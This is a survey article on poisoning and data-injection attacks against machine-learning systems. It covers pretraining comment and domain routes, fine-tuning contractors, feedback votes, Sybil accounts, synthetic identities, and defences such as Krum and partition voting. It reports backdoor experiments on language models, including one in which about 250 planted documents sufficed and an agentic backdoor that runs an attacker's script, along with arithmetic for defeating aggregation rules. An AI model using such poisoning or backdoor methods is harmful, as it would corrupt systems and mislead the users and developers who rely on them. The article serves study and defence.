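# Data injection attacks on machine-learning pipelines and the synthetic identities used to pass them

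## How fabricated records and identities enter a machine-learning system

Data injection means adding fabricated records to the data that a machine-learning system learns from or looks up. A record may be a web page, a star rating, a label on a photograph or a paragraph in a company's files. An algorithm derives most of the system's behavior from these records, so anyone who supplies them has some influence on the result. The developers of large systems take records from millions of people they have never met. Some of those people submit false information, lie about who they are, or do both.

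Data poisoning overlaps with data injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. The purpose is to change how the trained model behaves. Someone who swaps the labels on existing photographs for that purpose poisons the data without adding any records. A survey worker who makes up answers to finish sooner injects fabricated records, but may not know or care that a model will be trained on them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a related distinction between passive contamination and active poisoning, in which an attacker selects text to cause some later behaviour.

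Poisoning attacks also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they target. Some try to make the model worse at everything, which a developer who monitors accuracy will usually notice. Others change the output only for a few chosen cases. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from planted records and shows only when a chosen word or pattern, the trigger, is present. In the first backdoor attack, which Vassilev and colleagues date to 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them. The classifier then gave the researchers' chosen label to any image with the patch. The usual measure of such an attack is its success rate, the share of test cases in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted.

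### Who can write to each stage

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained in several rounds, each with its own suppliers of data. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of text taken mostly from the web. Programs called crawlers fetch the pages, and the developer filters them. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) lists news agencies, governments, companies, bloggers and Wikipedia's volunteer writers among the sources of that text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 tokens a minute without sleep would take about 84,000 years to read them all.

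The simplest way to add data at this stage is to publish a web page. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, but it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, while Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, supplies 97%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and examines comment sections instead, finding comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. On such pages, a stranger can post text on someone else's domain, sometimes without logging in.

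Fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes how the model answers, uses records that people write for that purpose. In the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues reproduce from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, people first write ideal answers for the model to imitate. People then compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model to score the first one's output. Members of the public cannot add records to this collection directly, but they can apply to do the work. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) names outside contractors as a group that adversaries could infiltrate. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds crowdsourcing and open-source contributions, which are hard to vet, so an attacker could mix in malicious examples. These descriptions do not establish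 how often such attacks happen.

After a model is released, users can also add training data by voting on its responses. OpenAI said that its April 25, 2025 ChatGPT update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. No attacker was involved, but the update shows that votes from ordinary accounts have been used to train a major product. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses such votes. The attacker chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the response, so the attacker must get it to produce a false statement before upvoting it. The researchers tested the attack on models of about 7 billion parameters, using simulated feedback logs. Their results are stronger evidence of a weakness in the training method than in any company's product, because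 companies may filter votes.

Systems that learn continuously from use have a longer record of trouble. Vassilev and colleagues list three cases:

- Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than 24 hours of conversation with Twitter users.
- Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in an effort to mistrain Gmail's spam filter.
- Somebody submitted many similar samples of one family of ransomware through a virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal scanning service came to misclassify that family.

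In each case the attackers supplied their material after the system was already running and counted on its next update.

Federated learning spreads training over many devices. Each phone or hospital computer trains on its own data and sends the resulting update to a server, which combines the updates into a single model. The server never receives the underlying records. A dishonest participant can put false records on its own device. It can also skip the records and alter the update directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. Attacks meant to lower the shared model's accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of the participants, so an attacker has a reason to pose as many participants at once.

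The last entry point is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents when somebody asks a question, and the model answers from the passages that the search returns. The collection may be a company's internal files, which employees can edit, or the web, where anyone can publish. A planted passage takes effect as soon as the search returns it. Deleting the passage ends its effect, because the model itself has not changed.

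*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, where outsiders can add data by publishing web pages, from later stages, where the attacks it reviews assume access that ordinary web users lack. This distinction seems right for contractors' answers and private document collections. It doesn't hold for every later stage, because any account holder can vote on a chatbot's answers and many chatbots now search the open web before they answer.

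### Other attacks that share the word

In prompt injection, the planted text is an instruction, such as an order hidden in a web page to recommend a certain shop. A planted record on the same page would instead state falsely that the shop had won an award. The hidden order can work because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document may act as a command. They also class poisoned retrieval collections as indirect prompt injection, since in both cases the attacker controls a document that will reach the model. That grouping is reasonable for sorting attacks by what the attacker has access to, but sorting by content is more useful for judging defences. A filter that detects commands may catch the hidden order, but it will not flag a plain false sentence about an award.

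Biometric injection attacks feed prepared images or video into an identity check in place of the live camera feed. They can help a false contributor open an account, but they target the check and do not add anything to the training data. Electrical engineers use "false data injection" to mean falsified sensor readings that mislead power grid operators about the state of their network. These attacks target a control system in operation, and usually no model is learning from the readings.

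### Three kinds of false contributor

An invented person is the easiest fake identity to produce. Someone makes up a name, a birthday and perhaps a face, which is enough to sign up for a site that asks only for an email address.

An identity assembled from real and false details, a type American lenders know well, takes more work to create and survives closer inspection. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes the offence as using "a combination of personally identifiable information (PII) to fabricate a person or entity" to commit a dishonest act that benefits the fraudster. A group of 12 fraud experts wrote the definition, which was released in April 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1*. The module separates the creation of the identity from its use in fraud. The experts also divided identifying information into primary and supplemental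 elements. Primary elements, such as a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number, are typically unique to one person when combined. Supplemental elements, such as an email address, a phone number or a digital footprint, can support an identity but cannot establish one.

The experts wrote for the payments industry, and most of the uses they list concern credit and crime. The use closest to data work is applying for a job under a synthetic identity because the applicant cannot or will not use their own details. The experts' classification of identity elements also applies outside payments. A review site or forum that asks for an email address and a phone number collects only supplemental elements, which do not establish anyone's identity under the Federal Reserve's scheme.

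Both the invented person and the assembled one are synthetic identities, because neither corresponds to a real person. A borrowed account is one that a real person opened under their own name and somebody else now uses. The owner may have lent, rented or sold it, or a thief may have taken it. Because the owner enrolled with genuine documents and their own face, a check that compares the applicant with a passport at enrolment will correctly pass the account, and the deception starts only when another person logs in.

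Attackers often don't need a false identity. Crawlers fetch pages without checking who owns them, so anyone can add a false claim to the web that pretraining and retrieval draw on by posting it on their own website under their own name. An attacker can also buy a lapsed domain as an ordinary customer with a valid credit card. False identities are useful where someone approves contributors individually, as employers of data labellers do, or where the system counts contributors, as with ratings and votes. Using many identities to be counted as many participants is called a Sybil attack, which has its own formal theory. People also use false identities to get back in after a ban.

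### Four questions that a check can answer

Checks on people and data differ in what they establish, and it helps to ask of each one which of these questions it answers:

1. Is the contributor a real person?
2. Does that person count only once?
3. Did the record arrive unaltered from its stated source?
4. Is the record true?

Identity proofing, or checking that an applicant is real and is who they claim to be, addresses the first. The second requires comparing accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Use Case* on identity verification illustrates both with a made-up loan applicant, Joe Smith. He was supposedly born in the 1950s and lives in New York, but his Social Security number was issued in California in 2008. His email address has never appeared in a credit application, and known criminals have used his home address. The software scores him 916 out of 999. It then finds three more applicants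 with the same surname, the same address and the same first five digits in their Social Security numbers, whose numbers all first appeared in a credit application on the same day. Any one of these applicants might be unusual but genuine, but the four together look like a fraud ring.

Provenance, a record of where data came from and what has been done to it, addresses the third question. One common tool is the cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers also publish hashes of the data, so that a developer who downloads the pages later can detect when a domain has changed hands and now serves different content.

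A hypothetical product review shows how the fourth question can remain unanswered. A customer buys a kettle that comes with an offer of a refund for a five-star review. She writes that she has used it twice a day for a year without a leak, although she has owned it for only a week and it leaks. The shop has confirmed that she is a real person by comparing her passport with live video of her face. It has also searched its other accounts for the same face and payment card and found no duplicates. It publishes a hash of its review file, and a developer who licenses the file computes the same hash, confirming that the file has not been altered. All these checks worked as intended, but the developer's training data now include a false review.

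If Dana had written an accurate review under an invented name, she would have failed the first check. A site that rejects everyone it cannot verify will therefore lose some true records. But if each real person counts only once, the kettle's maker has to find and pay a thousand customers to get a thousand false reviews, instead of making up a thousand accounts in an afternoon. The shop can also ban Dana and keep her from returning under another name. The first two questions may therefore matter a great deal for limiting how many false records an attacker can add, even though answering them doesn't show whether any single record is true.

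### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem about fake identities or false records holds for any system that meets its assumptions, but someone still has to show that a real system does. Controlled experiments can show that planted records cause a change in a model's behaviour by comparing a model trained with them to one trained without them. However, the researchers place those records in the data themselves, while an outsider would first have to find a way to get them there.

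Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in archived pages with planted text and followed it through text extraction and filtering, without posting anything on a live site. This kind of study estimates how much planted text gets through the pipeline it copies, so a developer with different filters could see a different figure.

Observing live chatbots can show that a commercial product repeats a planted claim, but often not whether the claim entered through training or through retrieval a second earlier. Case reports prove that false accounts have been created, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens because they omit the accounts that nobody caught. Tests of the checks yield error rates only for the attacks that the testers tried. The Federal Reserve's Joe Smith is an illustration without an error rate, so it cannot be used to estimate how many honest people with a late-issued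 Social Security number and a new email address would score as badly.

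## What theory says about fake identities and false records

Much of the theory about counting each participant only once comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files for one another and no company is in charge. Such a network might keep a file on five computers in case one loses or alters it, but this precaution is worthless if one person runs all five.

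### Why a network of strangers cannot count its members

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), named the attack and proved that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot prevent it, except under conditions that no large network meets. His model favors the defender, since all messages arrive, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography stops anyone from impersonating an existing member. The defender still has to determine whether two identities belong to two participants or to one.

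Without a central authority, a member can directly test whether identities belong to different participants only by setting a task that one participant could not do alone. Douceur considers requiring participants to reply within a short time, store a large block of random data, or solve a computational puzzle. Each task uses up a limited resource, but participants have unequal amounts of it. An attacker whose machine is 50 times as powerful as the weakest one the network admits can pass as 50 members. Making the puzzle harder shuts out honest people with old laptops.

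The network also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one machine to solve puzzles under one name after another, with no limit on the number of identities. Any website that lets people sign up whenever they like has this weakness. Testing storage instead partly solves the problem, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data, but honest members must then fill most of their disks with test data for as long as they belong.

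Suppose instead that the network admits anyone for whom enough existing members vouch. Once an attacker holds enough identities to meet that threshold, they can vouch for as many more as the attacker wants. Even an attacker with the weakest machine can gain extra identities if members run their tests at different times. In a network that has 1,000 honest members and requires 50 members to vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can approach 50 members at a time, under a new name each time, and end up with 20 identities. If the network can tolerate a third of its identities being hostile, it can then tolerate only one hostile participant in 60, because each can hold 20 identities.

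Douceur concludes that stopping fake identities would require participants to have nearly identical resources and the whole network to test all identities simultaneously. The number of identities needed to vouch for another would also have to exceed the number of hostile participants. He thinks a large system can neither assume nor enforce these conditions. More than twenty years later, *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still traces these networks' vulnerability to the lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

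The proof does not apply to a company that runs its own accounts, because the company can act as the authority, for example by checking passports. But a company that asks only for an email address in effect makes email providers the authority, and they give out addresses freely. Douceur warned that a system can depend on an outside authority without its designers noticing. The storage system CFS, for example, identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on whoever allocated those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for the next version of the internet's addressing scheme would have removed much of that protection without any change to CFS.

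Some researchers still recommend resource tests as a minimal defence. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says these tests are meant to discourage the attack rather than prevent it, and notes that they fail when the attacker can still obtain enough identities. The number needed varies a great deal, and an attack on anonymity in Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, takes only two.

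### When a reputation score can resist fake accounts

A network could also admit everybody and rank them by reputation. Members state whom they trust, each statement becomes an arrow from one account to another, and a formula turns the arrows into scores. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examines when such a formula can resist fake accounts. A formula is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of arrows and not on whose accounts they connect. PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages, is an example. The paper shows that no symmetric formula can reliably stop an attacker from using fake accounts to climb the ranking.

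The argument is that an attacker can create a fake twin for every account in the network and copy all the arrows. The network then has two identical halves, so the attacker's twin of the most trusted member gets the same score as that member. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides on these results, gives a stronger version in which the impossibility result holds even if the attacker can add only one extra account.

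The solution is to measure trust from a chosen starting account. The max-flow method scores each account by how much trust can flow to it from the start through the links between accounts. Trust reaches an attacker's fake accounts only through the attacker's real one, so they can receive only what honest members already send the attacker, and no fake can outscore the real account. The attacker may still overtake somebody in rank, because rank also depends on other people's scores. PathRank, which scores an account by its best single path from the start, prevents this as well.

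But somebody has to pick the starting account, and the scores depend on that choice. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalization of reputations a necessary condition for resisting Sybil attacks. A single star rating that every visitor sees does not meet that condition. An ordinary average of stars treats all accounts alike, and the resulting harm is easy to calculate.

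### The price of half a star

Suppose 1,000 honest customers have rated a product, 200 at each score from 1 to 5. The mean and the median (the middle rating when they are sorted) are both 3. The seller wants to raise the mean to 3.5. The honest ratings are below that target by half a point on average, or 500 points in total. Each fake rating of 5 is 1.5 points above it, so the seller needs 334 fake accounts.

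Statisticians often recommend the median because one extreme value cannot move it far, but many fake ratings within the normal range can. If a fault in the site let somebody enter a rating of 504, that entry would raise the mean to 3.5 and leave the median at 3. The seller can instead add 201 fake 5s, a rating that 200 honest customers also gave. There are then 1,201 ratings, and the middle one, the 601st, is a 4 because only 600 customers gave 3 or less. This raises the median by a whole point with fewer accounts than it takes to raise the mean by half a point.

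Throwing out the highest and lowest tenth of the ratings before averaging makes matters worse. With 334 fakes, the site would discard 133 ratings of one, all honest, and 133 of the 534 ratings of five. The remaining ratings would average about 3.63, higher than the plain mean of 3.5. All these methods limit the harm from a few extreme values but offer much less protection against several hundred believable values.

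The remaining defence is to make the accounts expensive. At $0.10 each, 334 accounts cost $33.40, and at $5 each they cost $1,670 (both prices are illustrative). A check that raises the price from $0.10 to $5 would deter a seller who expects to earn $500 from the extra half star, but not one who expects $50,000.

This calculation can overstate or understate the seller's cost. If one account can rate 50 products, a $5 account costs ten cents per false rating, so the check hasn't raised the price of a rating. A tiresome check may also drive honest customers away. If half of them leave, in equal proportion at each score, the seller needs only 167 accounts and the bill falls to $835. But if the site catches and bans fake accounts, the seller must pay again for each replacement. That price acts as an entry fee, which Loiseau's slides give as the remedy for "whitewashing", or misbehaving and then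 returning as a new user.

Economists have also studied paying raters to be honest. Simply rewarding agreement does not work, as one of Loiseau's examples shows. Half of all products are good, and buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A disappointed buyer who works through these probabilities will still estimate a 54% chance that another buyer of the same product was satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead that buyer to claim satisfaction.

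The peer-prediction method fixes this by turning each report into a forecast of what another rater will report and paying the rater according to how good the forecast is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. But everybody reporting satisfaction is also an equilibrium. And if one seller controls both the account being assessed and the account it is compared with, the payment gives that seller no reason to be honest.

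### Krum and hostile updates

In federated learning and other kinds of shared training, participants send updates to the model, and the server usually averages them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single hostile participant who knows the other updates can set the average to any value. If nine participants propose raising a parameter by 1 and the tenth wants the average change to be −5, the tenth sends −59.

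Two hostile participants can defeat a defence in which the server selects the one update closest to all the others, measured by total squared distance. Suppose five honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends 100, which pulls the average up to 17.5, and the other sends exactly 17.5, so the server selects that update.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, ignores distant updates when it measures closeness. (Computer scientists call participants that may behave arbitrarily "Byzantine".) With n participants, of whom up to f may be hostile, the server takes these steps:

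1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours.
3. Apply the update with the smallest total.

In the example, n is 7 and f is 2, so each update has three neighbours. The update of 17.5 now scores about 807, while 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.06. Krum breaks the tie by choosing the lowest-numbered participant, so the server applies one of these three honest updates.

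The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so hostile participants must make up a little less than half of the total. Ten participants can include three hostile ones, and a hundred can include 48. The honest updates must also be independent draws from the same distribution, with little noise. For ten participants and three attackers, the paper's formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true adjustment to be less than about a ninth of the adjustment's size. Larger batches of data reduce the noise, but the condition becomes harder to meet as training settles and the true adjustments shrink. A common distribution looks doubtful for phones and hospitals, whose data differ. A hospital with unusual patients may send an honest update that looks hostile.

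Krum has the median's weakness too. If the two attackers in the example both send 1.2, they match the highest honest value, so three updates are now identical and another is close by at 1.1. Their score is 0.01, the lowest, so the server applies 1.2 when the honest average is 1.0. The attackers have chosen the result, although Krum has done what it is meant to do by keeping that result within the honest range. Experiments on shared training are needed to find out whether such nudges add up to anything harmful. Researchers are still working on variants of the rule, including the MultiKrum of *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

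### Letting separately trained models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how much a planted record can affect the finished system, whereas Krum limits a hostile participant's effect on a single training step. They divide the training data into k parts, train a model on each, and have the k models vote on every new input. They assign each record to a part by hashing its contents, so adding one record cannot move any other record to a different part. One inserted record therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote on any input.

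If 250 models vote 180 to 70 that a photograph shows a cat, the gap is 110 votes. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single planted record gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on it. Each model the attacker controls can switch its vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 54 planted records, the vote is 126 to 124 and the answer is still "cat". A 55th makes it 125 each, and the answer then depends on the rule for ties. Altering an existing record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the answer stays the same with up to 27 altered records.

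The result is a certificate for that one photograph. It guarantees that the answer would stay the same, but the answer could still be wrong. The guarantee also covers records already in the training set, so if 54 of them are false, deleting those would not change the answer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the protection extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the models trained without planted records.

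The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs for training). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Models | Accuracy | Records tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
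| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |

No certificate can exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many models. This is practical for digits, but with photographs the models get worse so quickly that adding more lowers both the guarantee and the accuracy. On one graphics processor, training on CIFAR-10 takes about 75 minutes for 50 models and about five hours for 1,000, although many can train in parallel. Every prediction requires running all the models.

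The trade-off is far milder when the attacker can change only the labels. The developer can then train every model on all the photographs and split only the labels between them. With this method, 1,000 models reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 false labels. A developer who collects the photographs and hires strangers only to label them is therefore much safer than one who accepts photographs from strangers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends this work by using information from inside the models to measure their worst-case robustness.

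There may be little room to improve on partition voting in the general case. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method available comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Why language models are harder

A model that writes text has far more possible outputs than a classifier with ten labels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>100</sup> possible answers of 100 tokens. Models that write whole answers separately will rarely agree word for word, so their votes will be split among many answers. If they vote on one token at a time instead, a certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same, which is false if a planted record changes the second.

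Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, offer what they describe as the first certified guarantees for generated text. All the models vote on each token before any of them continues, and the whole passage gets the weakest certificate of any of its tokens. Ghitu and Wicker also certify that a given number of planted records cannot produce a particular harmful phrase, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, which is a less demanding guarantee than identical wording.

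In their largest test, the researchers had the system choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. For the median request, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. Accuracy was 67%, against 40% for the model without fine-tuning, but measuring how much accuracy was lost by splitting the data would require a comparison with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples. A response took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3, though with enough hardware, running the copies in parallel removes the delay.

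The guarantees were much weaker for models fine-tuned on people's preferences between answers. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 copies of the model, so they could not guarantee unchanged wording against more than nine poisoned records, however large the dataset. With plain voting, they could certify on average only about the first six tokens of a response against one poisoned record, and half a token or less against nine. Actual attacks succeeded less often than the theory allows. When they poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than they could certify against, voting cut the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

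These results cover fine-tuning data, not pretraining data, for models of one to four billion parameters, which are small by current standards. All 500 copies in the tool test began as the same pretrained model, so a document planted in its pretraining data would have reached every voter. A guarantee for pretraining would require pretraining each voter separately. Splitting the 11 trillion tokens estimated for a model with 520 billion parameters among 250 models would leave 44 billion for each, and all 250 would have to run for every answer. So it still seems true that nobody has shown partition voting to work for large language models as a whole, although these results show that it can work for fine-tuning small ones.

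### A limit that somebody has to supply

Both defences assume a limit on the size of the attack, and neither proof offers a way to find out whether that assumption is true. Krum's server must choose f before it can compute a score. A certificate for 54 records is reassuring only if the developer has some reason to think that the attacker planted no more than 54.

Any such limit is hard to defend when accounts are cheap. If a server has 100 honest phones, each fake phone adds one to both n and f, so Krum's condition holds with 97 fakes and fails at 98. Breaking it costs $9.80 at ten cents an account and $490 at five dollars. The server can rely on its chosen f only if something outside the algorithm, such as an identity check, keeps an attacker from adding the 98th phone.

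Another weakness of partition voting is that its certificates count records, and one account may submit 55 of them. A developer could assign records to parts by contributor, so that all records from one account reach the same model. The certificate would then count accounts, which helps if each account belongs to a different person, but Douceur's problem applies again here.

A central authority that checks passports can, in theory, limit each person to one account. In practice, owners can lend or rent out their accounts, so another identity costs whatever the cheapest willing owner charges for a login. People could also lend or rent out personhood credentials, a proposed way for someone to prove they are a distinct person without giving a name.

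Text from the open web is harder still, because there are no accounts for the developer to check. A crawler records a page's address, which does not reveal who wrote the comments on the page. A developer could limit the number of pages taken from each domain, but one person can comment on a thousand domains that belong to other people. Anyone applying these proofs to such a collection would have to guess f.

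## Experiments that train models on planted documents

The number of planted documents needed to change a model depends on the attacker's goal. A backdoor requires the model to learn one response to one trigger, which may rarely occur in ordinary text. An attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything has to outweigh a lot of good text. Changing the model's answers about a subject may fall in between, because the clean data often already contain many pages on that subject. Most of the good evidence is about backdoors.

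### Poisoning by percentage

In early experiments on pretraining, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues set this at 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker supplied 100 million. The planted documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers then fine-tuned every model into a chatbot on example answers and preference data, both of which included safety examples.

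They tested four planted behaviours separately:

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may hold private text | Yes | Survived, and above the smallest size leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
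| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | No | Survived |

The third result is hard to interpret. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models often wrote incoherent text, so the planted documents had affected them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which they trained on about 5% of the data used for the original models, were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. They also point out that Hubinger and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, when safety training failed to remove backdoors. But Hubinger's team had fine-tuned those backdoors into models that were already pretrained.

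The gibberish attack was the most potent, so Zhang and colleagues used it to look for the smallest effective dose. It clearly survived at 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. Since every model trained on the same amount of data, 100 billion tokens, the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number of documents mattered.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities separated the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They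 also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions in each dataset. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. To test for this, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant the writing was noticeably worse. It rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

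The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

These figures agree fairly well with those from the earlier experiment when measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish attack began to work somewhere between 100,000 and a million tokens. Souly's team found a threshold between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000. The comparison is only rough because Zhang's team tested its models after safety training and Souly's team did not.

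The extra clean text doesn't weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

The researchers checked the result with a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model called Pythia switch from English to German. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of planted documents the model had seen largely determined the success rate. But when they packed many planted documents into one batch, the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, the model needed more of them, perhaps because it has to make a certain number of separate adjustments. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered across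 batches, so this may not matter much in practice.

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset doesn't make it harder. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, planting 0.0035% of the training data would take about 229,000 documents, a serious undertaking, but one person could write 250 and post them on one website under one name. A rule of one account per person would therefore offer little protection unless sites also limited how much each account could post. However, 11 trillion tokens is 42 times the largest dataset in the experiment, and the 2026 pretraining experiments described below used models smaller than 13 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the count stays at 250 for the largest models.

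Souly and colleagues also put their 250 documents straight into the training set. If only one planted page in a hundred got through a developer's collection and filtering (an illustrative figure), the attacker would have to publish 25,000 pages to plant 250. Gibberish may be less likely to get through than other planted text, since some developers filter out text with high perplexity.

### Counting planted examples in fine-tuning

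Souly and colleagues tested again, this time in fine-tuning, whether an attack's success depends on the number of planted examples or on their share of the dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. For each planted example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, so that the model would learn the difference. For a given number of planted examples, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

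The title's "near-constant" is more accurate than "constant". On the curve the researchers fitted to these runs, making the dataset 100 times as large raises the number of planted documents needed for 80% success from about 30 to about 34. They acknowledge that other formulas could fit the same points.

They also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Those planted examples made up 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

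Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) repeated the finding with a different behaviour in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times and found that the number of planted examples decided whether a backdoor worked. None worked with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, a far higher threshold than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that, when training adjusted only a small set of added weights, about 23 planted examples reliably backdoored a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer reliably backdoored a 7-billion-parameter one.

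The number of planted examples an attack needs depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings, including the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the parameters. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Their figure of 250 documents was measured for one simple backdoor in pretraining. Their more general finding is that adding clean data does little to raise the number required.

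### Backdoors that survive the rest of training

An attacker who poisons pretraining data needs the backdoor to last until the developer releases the model. Souly and colleagues' main experiment ended at pretraining, but in an appendix they simulated safety training against the German backdoor by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test favours the defender because the defender knew which behaviour to train against, although the training examples did not contain the trigger.

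*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, with a backdoor planted among 4,500 examples meant to teach refusal. Poisoning 2% of them, or 90 examples, was enough for a success rate above 90%. Later training on clean preference data deactivated the backdoor.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. Three further rounds of training, all on clean data, then turned the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script controlled by the attacker.

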